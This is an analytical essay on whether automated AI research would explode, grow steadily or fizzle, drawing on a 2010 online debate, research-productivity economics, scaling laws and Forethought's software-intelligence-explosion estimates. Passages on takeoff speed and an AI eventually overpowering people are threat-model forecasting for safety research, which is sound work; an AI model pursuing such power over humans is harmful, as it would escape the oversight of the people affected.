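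In Keynes's terms, Nesov thought that the two assertions about AI had no weight, and XiXiDu thought that they had some weight but cancelled out. Both views leave the bystander's probability where it was, so the two men disagreed less than they seemed to. But the views differ on how much the bystander should respond to new evidence. One good measurement of r should considerably change the mind of someone who is at even odds out of ignorance, but should hardly affect someone who is at even odds because careful measurements keep finding values close to 1.

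Keynes also noted that a claim and its denial always have the same weight, since evidence for one is equally evidence against the other. That is probably part of the appeal of XiXiDu's idea. But equal weight does not make two claims equally probable. If the evidence makes an explosion 90 percent likely, the denial has the same weight but a probability of 10 percent.

*Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* reports that Jochen Runde and, implicitly, the philosopher James Joyce rejected the rule that new evidence always adds weight. Runde argued that new evidence may reveal how limited the existing evidence is. In the 2010 debate, for example, a reader impressed by rwallace's long list of cases may then learn that most of them do not measure the speed of research. This reader has one more fact but less relevant evidence than they thought. A long debate can therefore leave a bystander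 nearly as uninformed as no debate would, even if it feels balanced.

### Two arguments that are not opposites

The claim about doubling resources and the claim about another jump are not opposites, though XiXiDu treated them as such. The two main arguments in the wider debate, the cost argument and the narrow-window argument, are also compatible. If rising costs rule out an explosion, the returns exponent r is not above 1, and if steady growth is an unlikely coincidence, r is not close to 1. If both arguments are right, r is well below 1 and self-improvement fizzles.

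Suppose, for example, that a bystander initially gives a fizzle, steady growth and an explosion a probability of one third each. Suppose also that the cost argument is 3 to 1 evidence against an explosion relative to each of the other outcomes, and that the narrow-window argument is equally strong evidence against steady growth relative to each of the others.

| | Fizzle | Steady growth | Explosion |
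|---|---|---|---|
| Before either argument | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After the cost argument | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| After both arguments | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The opposing camps' arguments are equally strong, but they do not cancel out. They leave the bystander thinking a fizzle is the most likely outcome, which neither Yudkowsky nor rwallace predicted.

The clash comes from rwallace's further claim that a self-improving AI would keep up steady exponential growth, as he thought chip design had. This means that r equals 1, which the narrow-window argument directly contradicts. If his examples favor steady growth 3 to 1 over either alternative, the narrow-window argument cancels them exactly and all three outcomes return to 33 percent, so XiXiDu's idea works in this case.

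A careful bystander would therefore need to decide which of rwallace's claims his evidence supports. His examples were mostly cases of steady growth, and they count against an explosion only because they suggest that r is near 1. Anyone who uses them to rule out high values of r should also accept that they make values near 1 more likely, which weakens the narrow-window argument and the 60 percent probability of a fizzle that depends on it. A case for rising costs that did not rely on steady growth, such as direct measurements of how fast research gets harder, would be easier to combine with the narrow-window argument.

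The strength of the narrow-window argument also depends on the form of the growth equation. Ord noted that economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" when progress depends on a power of current capability, because it requires an exponent of exactly 1. He replied that this conclusion rests mostly on the assumption of a power law. Suppose that A is the number of AI researchers and that each contributes in proportion to log A, because they learn a little from one another's work. Total progress is then proportional to A log A, and growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. Someone who thinks equations like this are reasonably likely has less reason to believe that growth must either fizzle out or become infinite in a finite time. Ord still considered this middle zone narrow, since growth could easily drop out of it if ideas became harder to find.

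### A forecast with two peaks

A bystander who cannot choose between the two sides may be unsure which of two very different things will happen. In that case, predicting something in the middle, such as moderately fast progress, is a mistake.

In the generation model, ten doublings of research speed take 45 months with a cost factor of 1.5 and 113 years with a cost factor of 3. For someone who gives these two cases even odds, the average is about 58 years, even though they see no chance of the process taking close to 58 years. A government that spread its preparations over 58 years would finish 54 years too late in the first case and 55 years early in the second.

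The average is also arbitrary. Averaging the logarithms of the two times is as reasonable as averaging the times themselves, and it gives about 21 years. Neither figure has a lower average error than the other. Any guess between 45 months and 113 years will be wrong by about 55 years on average, because moving it closer to one outcome moves it farther from the other by the same amount.

More evidence won't necessarily bring the two peaks together. Keynes gave an example in which a quantity might have any whole value from 5 to 9, and new evidence shows that it must be 5, 8 or 9. The conclusion now rests on more evidence, but a single best guess will typically be further off, because values in the middle have been ruled out. The narrow-window argument works the same way, so if it is sound, a person who learns of it should become less sure how long takeoff will last.

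The two cases in the model separate quickly once the process starts. Both begin with a generation that takes 12 months, but the second takes 9 months in the explosion and 18 in the fizzle, so after 21 months it would be either finished or only half done. Real research is much noisier, and a delay might have other causes. Still, someone who expects 58 years might see no reason to look for this difference in the first few years, while a two-peaked forecast gives a reason to look and shows what to watch for.

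### Acting without a forecast

The two sides also gave opposing advice, so a bystander who thinks their predictions equally likely cannot follow both. rwallace recommended progress in every area as fast as possible. He called this the one reliable safeguard for anybody who feared a hostile AI, because it would leave no neglected gap for an AI to fill suddenly. He also thought delay was harmful, since every lost year might be irreplaceable. Yudkowsky wanted people to solve safety before anyone built a self-improving AI.

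Several commenters argued that an unresolved forecast does not justify dismissing the danger. One accepted rwallace's essay as some evidence against overconfident predictions of an intelligence explosion, but not as enough to dismiss an explosion as a threat to humanity's survival. Perplexed applied the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence to claims of the form "We don't have to worry about that, anymore." In an earlier comment on *Hard Takeoff*, a reader suggested planning for "the most dangerous survivable situations".

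The reasoning is sound if the preparations work. Suppose a safety programme costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a loss of 100 units if an explosion happened. It is then worth funding at any probability of an explosion above 1 percent, so people who put that probability at 10 percent and at 60 percent should both fund it. If the programme has only a 5 percent chance of preventing the loss, the threshold rises to 20 percent, and only those at 60 percent should fund it. The forecast matters most when nobody knows how to prepare, which was nearly the case in 2010.

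A stronger reply is that the same reasoning applies to every frightening possibility that nobody has ruled out. On the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel observed that people who study threats to human survival worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Someone first hearing of such a threat might reasonably give it about a 10 percent chance of leading to disaster. If that estimate is about right, resolving ten such threats would show, on average, that nine were harmless. People would stop worrying about those nine, but they would still give a 10 percent chance to the threats that nobody could analyse. A worry may therefore last for decades even if nobody finds further evidence for it.

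I think this is a good reason not to treat the persistence of the debate as a sign of danger, but it is not a reason to lower the estimate. If a threat resists analysis, its estimated probability stays at 10 percent until somebody learns something about it, and 10 percent is a lot for a threat to everyone's survival. Keynes made a related distinction in his later work on economics. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) quotes his warning that it would be foolish to give great weight to "matters which are very uncertain" when forming expectations. In a footnote he added that "very uncertain" did not mean the same as "very improbable". His warning is a reason to be cautious about plans that depend on one forecast, but not a reason to treat an uncertain explosion as an unlikely one.

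Nesov went further and argued that the case for early safety work does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Another commenter, Jonii, had pointed out that an AI with only a small advantage over people and their computers would eventually overpower them, even if slowly. Nesov agreed and called the explosion "pretty much irrelevant at this point", even if it was real. He thought so much was at stake that work on AI whose goals are good for people was worth starting even if no disaster was imminent. Jordan similarly argued that if self-improvement stopped after one or two rounds, the resulting AI could still be powerful enough to make safety essential.

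Hanson gave the best answer to this in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017). Companies, cities and nations are already more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter too. Law, competition, social norms and politics keep them mostly under control, although outsiders know little about their inner workings. Hanson saw no reason why the same methods should fail with AI unless one small project could overtake the rest of the world within hours to months, a scenario known as "foom". Without foom, he thought the main reason left to work on the problem so early was to keep all future generations under the control of the present one, which seemed to him very hard and not obviously worthwhile. A low probability of foom could therefore greatly reduce the value of safety work now. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he added that people will know more about the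 problem later, and that effort devoted to it now is not available for anything else.

Hanson's argument answers Nesov's directly, because even an enormous problem may be easier to solve in thirty years, so the size of the stakes does not determine when the work should start. But his argument is weaker against an explosion that involves a whole industry. Competition would still restrain each lab, since none would overtake the rest, but courts and legislatures would work at a human pace while the companies they regulate got faster every few months. His reasons for waiting are also weaker than they were in 2017. He expected people to understand the problem better once they knew more about how AI systems were built, and researchers no longer have to guess what those systems will look like, because companies now use them to write most of the code for new ones.

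Waiting also leaves very different amounts of time at the two peaks. Someone who waits to see three generations before deciding would use up 28 months of the 45-month explosion, leaving 17 months to prepare. In the 113-year fizzle, the same three generations take less than five years, and more than a century remains.

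## How fast research costs have risen in practice

rwallace supported his doubling rule with examples he had picked himself, from chess to spaceflight. Economists have measured more systematically how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. Most of their records are about human researchers working on things other than AI, but they put numbers on the cost factor g, which nobody did in 2010.

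### More researchers for the same growth

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They define research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of researchers who produce it. If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2 percent a year, and it later takes 200 to achieve the same 2 percent, research productivity has halved. They count researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. A company that spends $10 million a year on research when such workers earn $100,000 therefore counts as having 100 "effective" researchers, even if some of the money went on equipment.

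"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) uses Moore's law as its main example. This is the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The pace hardly changed between 1971 and 2014, but the effective number of researchers behind it rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7 percent a year, halving about every ten years.

The 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues reports that research productivity in corn, soybeans and wheat fell by between 3 and 10 percent a year from 1969 to 2009. In cotton, it rose slightly by one of the two measures of research effort.

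For medicine, the economists measured the years of life gained as fewer people died of a disease, and they measured research effort by counting either scientific publications or clinical trials. For cancer as a whole, research productivity halves every 12 years if one counts trials, but only every 116 years if one counts publications. Productivity also rose considerably between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, so research in a field can get easier for a while.

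These cases might be unrepresentative, so the economists also looked at publicly traded American companies. Research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of them. On average, a company needed 15 times as many researchers as thirty years earlier to grow at the same rate, measured by sales or other indicators of size.

Research productivity could hold steady across the whole economy if people kept inventing new kinds of products as the old ones became harder to improve. To check this, Bloom and colleagues used total factor productivity, the part of economic output that more workers and more capital do not explain. Research effort in the United States has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity has slowed by a little under half, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep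 growing at the same pace.

### What the figures imply for an explosion

Falling research productivity means that each equal percentage improvement takes more research than the last, so g is above 1, as rwallace thought. An explosion requires g to be below the speed factor h, but a record of steady growth from rising effort does not show whether it is. Bloom and colleagues use a growth equation developed by Jones, one of the four economists, and later adapted to AI by Ord. They leave out its allowance for duplicated work and keep the exponent β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate, the technology eventually improves at that rate divided by β, so growth is steady whether β is large or small.

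The rate at which research productivity falls is also a poor guide to β, because it depends on how fast companies hire researchers. Research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the economy as a whole. But chips improved by 35 percent a year, while total factor productivity grew by about 1.5 percent, so chips improved much more for each increase in research effort. Bloom and colleagues think companies assigned so many researchers to chips because demand for computing was growing fast.

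A better comparison is 2^β, the factor by which the research needed to double the level of the technology rises with each doubling. If that level were itself the speed of research, 2^β would equal g, and the returns exponent r would be 1/β. The table gives 2^β and 1/β for the values of β in the 2017 draft.

| Field | Years for research productivity to halve | β | Research per doubling, relative to the previous doubling | r, if the technology did its own research |
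|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10 | 0.2 | 1.15 times | 5 |
| Listed companies' sales | 6 | 1.1 | 2.1 times | 0.9 |
| Whole economy | 13 | 3.4 | 11 times | 0.3 |
| Corn, by two measures of research effort | 7 to 11 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 23 to 147 times | 0.14 to 0.22 |

The last column is hypothetical, because corn does no research and a chip with twice as many transistors does not make its designers twice as fast. But it shows that research getting harder everywhere does not determine whether an explosion would occur. Something that did all its own research would go through an explosion if it improved as easily as chips, but would fizzle if it improved as slowly as corn.

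rwallace had put the increase at twofold per generation of chips, measured in computing power. By the economists' measure, each doubling took only about 15 percent more research. Both could be right, because Bloom and colleagues adjusted spending for wages and not for the falling price of computers. Chip companies' computing power may have doubled with every generation while their effective staff grew slowly. Still, if computing power had been doing most of the work, its growth would belong in the research effort, and β would be well above 0.2. The figure of 5 therefore depends on treating people as the main input.

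### Disputes about the measure

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues objected in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result for chips depends on how one defines an idea. Bloom and colleagues assumed that each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors. The percentage growth was constant while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold. But if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose 64,000-fold, because the yearly increase in transistors was about 1.16 million times larger by 2014 than in 1971.

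Guzey and colleagues also accused Bloom and colleagues of changing the definition of an idea from field to field. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues defined an idea as adding a fixed amount of life expectancy, because life expectancy had risen in a roughly straight line. Crop yields had also risen in a straight line, but for crops they defined an idea as adding a fixed percentage. Guzey and colleagues argued that if researchers choose whichever definition makes past progress look steady, research productivity will fall whenever the number of researchers rises, whatever the actual pace of progress.

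Bloom and colleagues had conceded part of this in their article. They called their definition of an idea convenient and wrote that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That is a sensible reply for economists, who want to know whether living standards can keep growing by the same percentage, but it means giving up the claim that ideas in the ordinary sense are running out.

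The dispute matters less for an intelligence explosion, because r compares doublings with doublings, without counting ideas. A 1.16-million-fold increase in transistors is about 20.1 doublings, and an 18-fold increase in researchers is about 4.2. Dividing 4.2 by 20.1 gives a β of about 0.2 on either definition.

Disagreement about the research effort itself is more serious. In an example from an OECD chapter on the debate, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008 while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. The growth rate of yields fell from 1.5 to 1 percent, which Bloom and colleagues would count as evidence that ideas were getting harder to find. Others would not, since the same effort kept producing the same yearly gain in bushels. In Jones's equation, constant effort and constant absolute gains mean that β is exactly 1, the borderline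 between a fizzle and an explosion. The 2017 draft estimated β at 4.5 or more for corn, mainly because the research it counted had grown enormously. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, also used American agriculture to dispute the fall in research productivity, although they accepted that research effort had risen considerably.

Growth may also be slowing for reasons unrelated to research. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) examined 45 years of patents at American companies and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had risen. Companies with faster patent growth also had faster productivity growth, and that relationship held fairly steady, but the growth that patents did not explain declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which discusses an earlier version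 of the study, reports that companies now get three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. A patent counts as a breakthrough here if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

The magazine blames markets, in which less productive companies have been gaining ground on more productive ones. A patent count is a rough measure, since companies can file more patents without better ideas. But if the market explanation is even partly right, the figure of 3.4 for the whole economy is too pessimistic for AI research. An AI lab can use its own improvement as soon as it works, whereas a farmer may take years to hear about a better seed and buy it, and a better product may never win customers from an established rival.

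### Thorstad's use of the evidence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not supported well enough, and that the defences by Chalmers and Bostrom both fail. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of his paper gives Moore's law as the example. He also holds that the claim that growth will keep accelerating for a long time is extraordinary, so people should think it unlikely until they have very good evidence.

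Moore's law is a poor example for Thorstad's argument, since chips had by far the smallest β in the 2017 draft. If AI research became harder only as fast as chip research did, rising costs would not prevent an intelligence explosion. The figures for crops and for the whole economy support him better, because costs there rose much faster than the technology improved. His separate point that faster chips have brought diminishing gains in intelligence also helps, because an AI that doubled the speed of its chips might become only slightly better at research.

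He can fairly demand strong evidence from people who confidently predict an explosion, but the research records don't provide strong evidence against one either. They include values of β above and below 1, so a forecast requires a judgment about whether AI research is more like chip research or corn research.

### What the leading AI companies spend

AI companies have increased their spending far faster than the industries that Bloom and colleagues studied. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, that Anthropic's spending on computing power grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At fourfold a year, spending grows 18-fold in just over two years, while research effort on chips took 43 years to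 grow that much.

These totals are an imperfect measure of research. They include computers used to answer customers' questions as well as those used to train new models and run experiments, so they may grow because a product sells well. They also leave out salaries. Because computing power keeps getting cheaper, the amount the companies buy has grown even faster than their spending.

The division between staff and machines is also becoming less clear. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions OpenAI's "soaring" internal spending on AI coding. A lab that pays for AI programmers adds research labour without hiring anyone, so its headcount will increasingly understate its research effort.

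More money has probably bought much of the recent progress. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls increased computing power, for both training and running models, "fundamentally what allows AI capabilities to advance", with better algorithms and data also important. But companies may have chosen to spend more than the next step required. Investors who expect large profits will pay for a fourfold increase even if a twofold one would also have produced a better model, just a few months later. As with chips, fast-growing demand can make research productivity plunge even when the research hasn't become especially hard.

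The increase cannot continue at this rate for long unless the supply of chips keeps up. According to Epoch AI's list, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. If one company's computing power grows fourfold in the same time, its share of the total rises by about half. At that rate, a company that starts with a tenth of the world's capacity would have all of it in less than six years. After that, it could grow only as fast as the industry builds chips, and progress that depended on outside resources would slow.

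### Scaling laws as a cost curve

AI developers can predict quite accurately how using more computing power will affect a language model's loss. The model learns by predicting text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. It is the average of −ln p over the tokens (words or parts of words) in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14 percent, and at 1.8 about 17 percent.

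A scaling law describes how loss falls as developers use more computing power, C, with larger models and more data. In its simplest form, loss is a power law:

loss = a × C^(−k).

Taking logarithms gives log(loss) = log a − k × log C, so each equal percentage fall in loss requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. If k is 0.05, doubling computing power reduces loss by only 3.4 percent, and halving loss takes twenty doublings, or about a million times as much computing power. In practice the curve also flattens, because nobody can predict text perfectly and some loss always remains.

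This is the closest thing in AI to the curve rwallace described, and it looks discouraging. But a model's usefulness can change much more than its loss. In a task of 100 steps where any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time almost never succeeds. If it makes a tenth as many mistakes, it succeeds 37 percent of the time. Another tenfold reduction raises this to 90 percent, and a further one to 99 percent. The same proportional reduction in mistakes can therefore barely change the success rate, raise it sharply, or add a little to an already high rate, depending on where the model starts.

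Loss also weights every token equally. A model can lower its loss by predicting common phrases better, which would not help anyone do research, while getting one crucial step in a proof right barely changes the average. Developers now train models to solve problems as well as to predict text, and let the models reason longer before answering. Both changes can make a model more useful without lowering its loss on ordinary text.

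A scaling law shows how much more computing power a developer needs to reach a lower loss with a fixed method. Researchers look for methods that reach the same loss with less computing power, which shifts the whole curve. A steep scaling law therefore does not imply a high cost factor for research. Finding g would require knowing how much more research each further improvement in methods takes.

### Old results and new ones

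Companies spend more on each new model, but repeating earlier results is rapidly getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that it fell by about 47 percent every quarter, or 13-fold a year. They estimate that this is four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell, and 18 times as fast as the cost of lithium batteries did.

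In early 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question, about 1/725 of the price. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports a similar trend on home computers, where the best freely available models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

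The cost of repeating an old result can fall while the cost of achieving the next new one rises. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion to develop a leading model that completes a certain task for $1. If prices fall 13-fold a year, some model will do the same task for less than a cent two years later. If the cost of developing a leading model meanwhile rises fourfold a year, the lab will then be spending $16 billion on its next one. The lower price of the old task does not refute rwallace's rule, which was about the next step, and the higher development cost does not mean that AI of a given quality is becoming more expensive.

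The two numbers also measure different activities. Roodman and Bye estimated the cost of running a model, which excludes the research and training that made the cheaper model possible. In the generation model, that research counts toward the cost factor, while cheaper running counts toward the speed factor. If the cost of running AI researchers of the same ability falls 13-fold, a lab with a fixed budget can run 13 times as many. They will not necessarily finish 13 times as soon, because they may have to wait for the same experiments.

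The rate of 13-fold a year is an average over different cases. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold in games. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that vary even more widely, from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold a year for some levels of performance.

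Some of the decline may have little to do with better technology. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. A reader of their article, Nils Lehr, pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be paying part of the customers' bill. Another reader, Mira, expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly than the cost of a test answer, because the cost of finished work includes failed attempts, checking and a person's approval. The difference between price and cost matters for self-improvement because a lab that runs its own models pays for the chips and electricity whatever it charges customers, so a price cut that only reduces its profit does not give it more AI researchers.

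## What measurements of AI research imply about an explosion

Records from other industries don't settle whether the returns exponent r for AI is above or below 1, since chips and corn fall on opposite sides. Epoch AI and Forethought have tried to estimate r from AI research itself. They focus on software, which can improve without new chip factories.

In their Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen once AI systems could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They assume that the amount of hardware stays fixed from then on, and they define a software intelligence explosion as progress that keeps getting faster under that condition. In reality, they expect the amount of hardware to grow, which they think would make an explosion more likely. By software they mean nearly everything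 except the chips, including training methods, training data and scaffolding (the programs around a model that let it use tools or work through a task in stages).

### Two growth rates

Eth and Davidson define r much as in the generation model, as the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Software has doubled when the improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the old AI on the same chips. A cleverer AI can therefore count as a doubling too, although someone must judge how many extra copies its cleverness is worth.

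As with chips and crops, one can make an estimate from the record of human research alone, by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of the research effort behind it.

Software's growth rate is the easier half to measure. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to run a leading image-recognition program fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, halving about every 15 months. It found that the computing power needed to train one halved about every 16 months, though Epoch AI estimated nine months. Epoch AI also estimated a halving time of eight months for training language models, with a 95 percent range from 5 to 14. The price of running a language model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, though not only because of better software. Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of about six months for both training and running.

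Epoch AI has compared gains of this kind with the growth of research in five fields, and Eth and Davidson added a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The table gives the cost factor g that each estimate implies, and how long ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) would take if AI did all the research and the first doubling took a month.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Cost factor g | Time for ten doublings |
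|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.64 | 4.8 months |
| Learning by trial and error (amount of data needed) | 1.6 | 1.54 | 4.0 months |
| Linear programming (dividing up limited resources) | 1.1 | 1.88 | 7.7 months |
| Satisfiability (finding true-or-false settings that meet a list of conditions) | 3.5 | 1.22 | 2.5 months |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 2.38 | 25 months |
| Algorithms in general | 4 | 1.19 | 2.5 months |

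Image recognition deserves the most weight, because the programs in that field are neural networks, like today's leading AI systems. The chess, satisfiability and linear programming software that Epoch AI studied mostly worked in other ways. An r of 1.4, with training efficiency doubling every nine months, means cumulative research on image recognition doubled roughly every 13 months. Epoch AI measured that research by counting people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks. Its range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. The ten doublings would take 25 months at the low end of that range and three months at the high end.

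That range doesn't include uncertainty about whether the number of authors is a good measure of research effort. If newcomers to a growing field are less able than its pioneers, effort has grown more slowly than the number of authors, and r is higher than estimated. If computing power per author has increased, effort has grown faster than the number of authors, and r is lower.

For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided a median improvement of 28 percent a year by the growth in programmers and computer science graduates, about 7 percent, which gives an r of about 4. They advised particular caution about this result. Another reason for caution is that close to half of the algorithm families in the data had barely improved in decades. The median is just above this group, so a slightly different selection of families could have reduced r to almost zero.

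Training efficiency is also a proxy for the compute needed to run AI researchers, which matters more directly to the feedback loop. Suppose a discovery lets a model half the size, trained on half as much data, do the same job. The new model needs half as much compute to run and a quarter as much to train. If all progress were like this, training efficiency would double twice as often as running efficiency, and an r of 1.4 for training would be only 0.7 for running. Eth and Davidson expect the two to improve at about the same pace, since some techniques reduce the compute needed to run models but not to train them. OpenAI's doubling times of 15 and 16 months for image recognition support this expectation, though they cover only one field over a few years.

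(Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also has an r, but there it is the exponent on an AI's capability in the growth equation. An r of 1.4 in the sense used here corresponds to about 1.3 in his, if researchers never duplicate one another's work. The border between fizzle and explosion is at 1 in both.)

### Doubling, doubling again and halving

Eth and Davidson adjusted the figure of 1.4 for r because the measurements behind it cover only the efficiency of basic training. Developers also improve a model after basic training, with better instructions, further training for particular tasks, and scaffolding. Anthropic had informally estimated that such work was worth a threefold increase in computing power each year, about as much as the gains in basic training. Eth and Davidson thought that including these gains might raise r by up to a factor of two.

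Eth and Davidson then allowed for abilities that older models lacked. An early text predictor, for example, could not hold a helpful conversation until developers trained it to, however much computing power it had. Such improvements have probably done more for AI's usefulness than lower costs have, and Eth and Davidson thought that including them might double r again. Their best guess for r was then roughly 1 to 4. This is still below their estimates for hardware, where r was about 7 over the long run and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They warned that both hardware estimates might be too high, because factories also became cheaper to run with practice and scale.

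Finally, they reduced the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while hardware was growing, whereas their scenario holds it constant. They gave a software intelligence explosion a 30 to 60 percent probability, assuming that hardware stayed constant and that people did not deliberately slow progress.

The borderline value of 1 is a factor of two from either end of the range of 0.5 to 2. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take 3.3 months at the top of the range and 85 years at the bottom. The corrections, two possible doublings of the estimate and a halving, are all informal judgments. They matter more than any uncertainty in the measurements, such as whether Epoch AI's figure for image recognition should have been 1.2 or 1.6. Someone who accepts the data but rejects one of the doublings of the estimate can reasonably expect a fizzle.

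Doubling r to account for work done after training may overstate the increase. The doubling adds a second stream of improvements to the output, so the researchers who produced them must also be counted in the input. If their number grew at the same rate as the rest of the field, r does double. But if it grew much faster, as it may have in a branch of research that hardly existed a few years earlier, r rises by less.

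r must fall eventually, but Eth and Davidson argued that fixed hardware can probably support AI far more capable than the first AI that can do all of its own research. By common estimates, a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations a second, or about 10^24 over the first thirty years of life. The largest AI systems of early 2025 took nearly 10^26 calculations to train. So if the estimates for the brain are about right, a hundredfold gain, or between six and seven doublings, would only make AI training as efficient as human learning.

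### Computing power that researchers cannot replace

Commenters in 2010 argued that human researchers were the bottleneck in chip design. Once AI does the research, the bottleneck may instead be computing power for experiments. Researchers test ideas largely by training models, so a million AI researchers sharing one cluster of chips would spend much of their time waiting to use it.

Economists describe how well one input can stand in for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to computing power, a lab that wants the most research for its money will raise its ratio of labour to computing power by σ percent. With labour L and computing power K equally important at the start, a common formula for the pace of research is

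pace = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows how much faster research goes when a lab gets more AI researchers but no more chips.

| Increase in researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100-fold | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2 times | 1,000 times | 250,000 times |

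If σ is 0.5, research on fixed hardware can never go more than twice as fast, so no explosion is possible, however high the returns to research were when hardware was growing. If σ is 1, there is no such limit, but doubling the number of researchers makes research only 41 percent faster. If labour and computing power had grown at the same rate in the past, r would then halve once computing power stopped growing, which is the size of the reduction Eth and Davidson made.

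However, computing power has probably grown faster than the number of researchers, which makes the problem worse. According to Eth and Davidson, the computing power used to train notable AI systems has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, or two doublings a year. Software efficiency has also doubled about twice a year. Suppose the number of researchers doubled every two years. Someone who credits researchers with all the progress gets an r of 4. But if computing power counted equally and σ was 1, the two inputs together grew by 1.25 doublings a year, and software efficiency doubled 1.6 times for each of those doublings. If computing power then stopped growing, only the number of researchers would still grow, and it has half the weight, so r would be 0.8.

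The same records are thus consistent with either an explosion or a fizzle, depending on how much of the progress came from computing power. If computing power had a weight of one fifth rather than one half, the calculation would give an r of 2.

Eth and Davidson offered several ways around the shortage. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers with time to spare could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and learn more from the data afterwards. They might also move to kinds of research that need fewer experiments, such as scaffolding, or even design AI systems by reasoning instead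 of training them.

These suggestions are sensible, but researchers have been doing some of these things all along. The computing power needed per experiment was already falling in the years from which the estimates come. Counting this fall as part of past growth in the example above means that the supply of experiments doubled four times a year rather than twice. If computing power has half the weight, r is then 0.9, even though experiments keep needing less computing power as software improves. Smaller experiments can also be less useful, as Eth and Davidson acknowledged, because an idea that works in a small model may not matter to a much larger one. And some past algorithms were easy to find only because researchers had not previously had enough computing power to use them, so such easy discoveries would run out if hardware were frozen.

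A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rough idea of how researchers value computing power relative to staff. The November report covers how coding agents, AI programs that write and run code on their own, have changed the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's computing power, or 40 percent of its headcount, to keep the best agents. If those two losses are equally harmful, computing power has a weight of about 0.6 when σ is 1. In the earlier example, with chips counted at face value, that would make r about 0.6.

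The answers are a reason to take the bottleneck seriously, although the question was hypothetical and a team that really lost its chips might learn to manage better than its members expect. We can infer little about σ from them, because a 40 percent change is tiny compared with the 100-fold and million-fold increases in the table. No lab has yet had a hundred times as many top researchers for the same chips, so any estimate of σ for that situation is a long extrapolation.

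### Training time and deliberate braking

A better idea may also have no effect until the next model is trained. Training the largest systems takes months, and if every round of self-improvement includes a run that long, training time limits the pace even when r is high.

Eth and Davidson expected retraining to delay an explosion but not prevent one. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, a lab can use the gain to train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. Suppose the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75 percent as long as the one before. The total time then stays under eight months, however many runs there are. If each run takes 90 percent as long, the total stays under 20 months. Davidson estimated separately that retraining would make the whole process up to three times as long.

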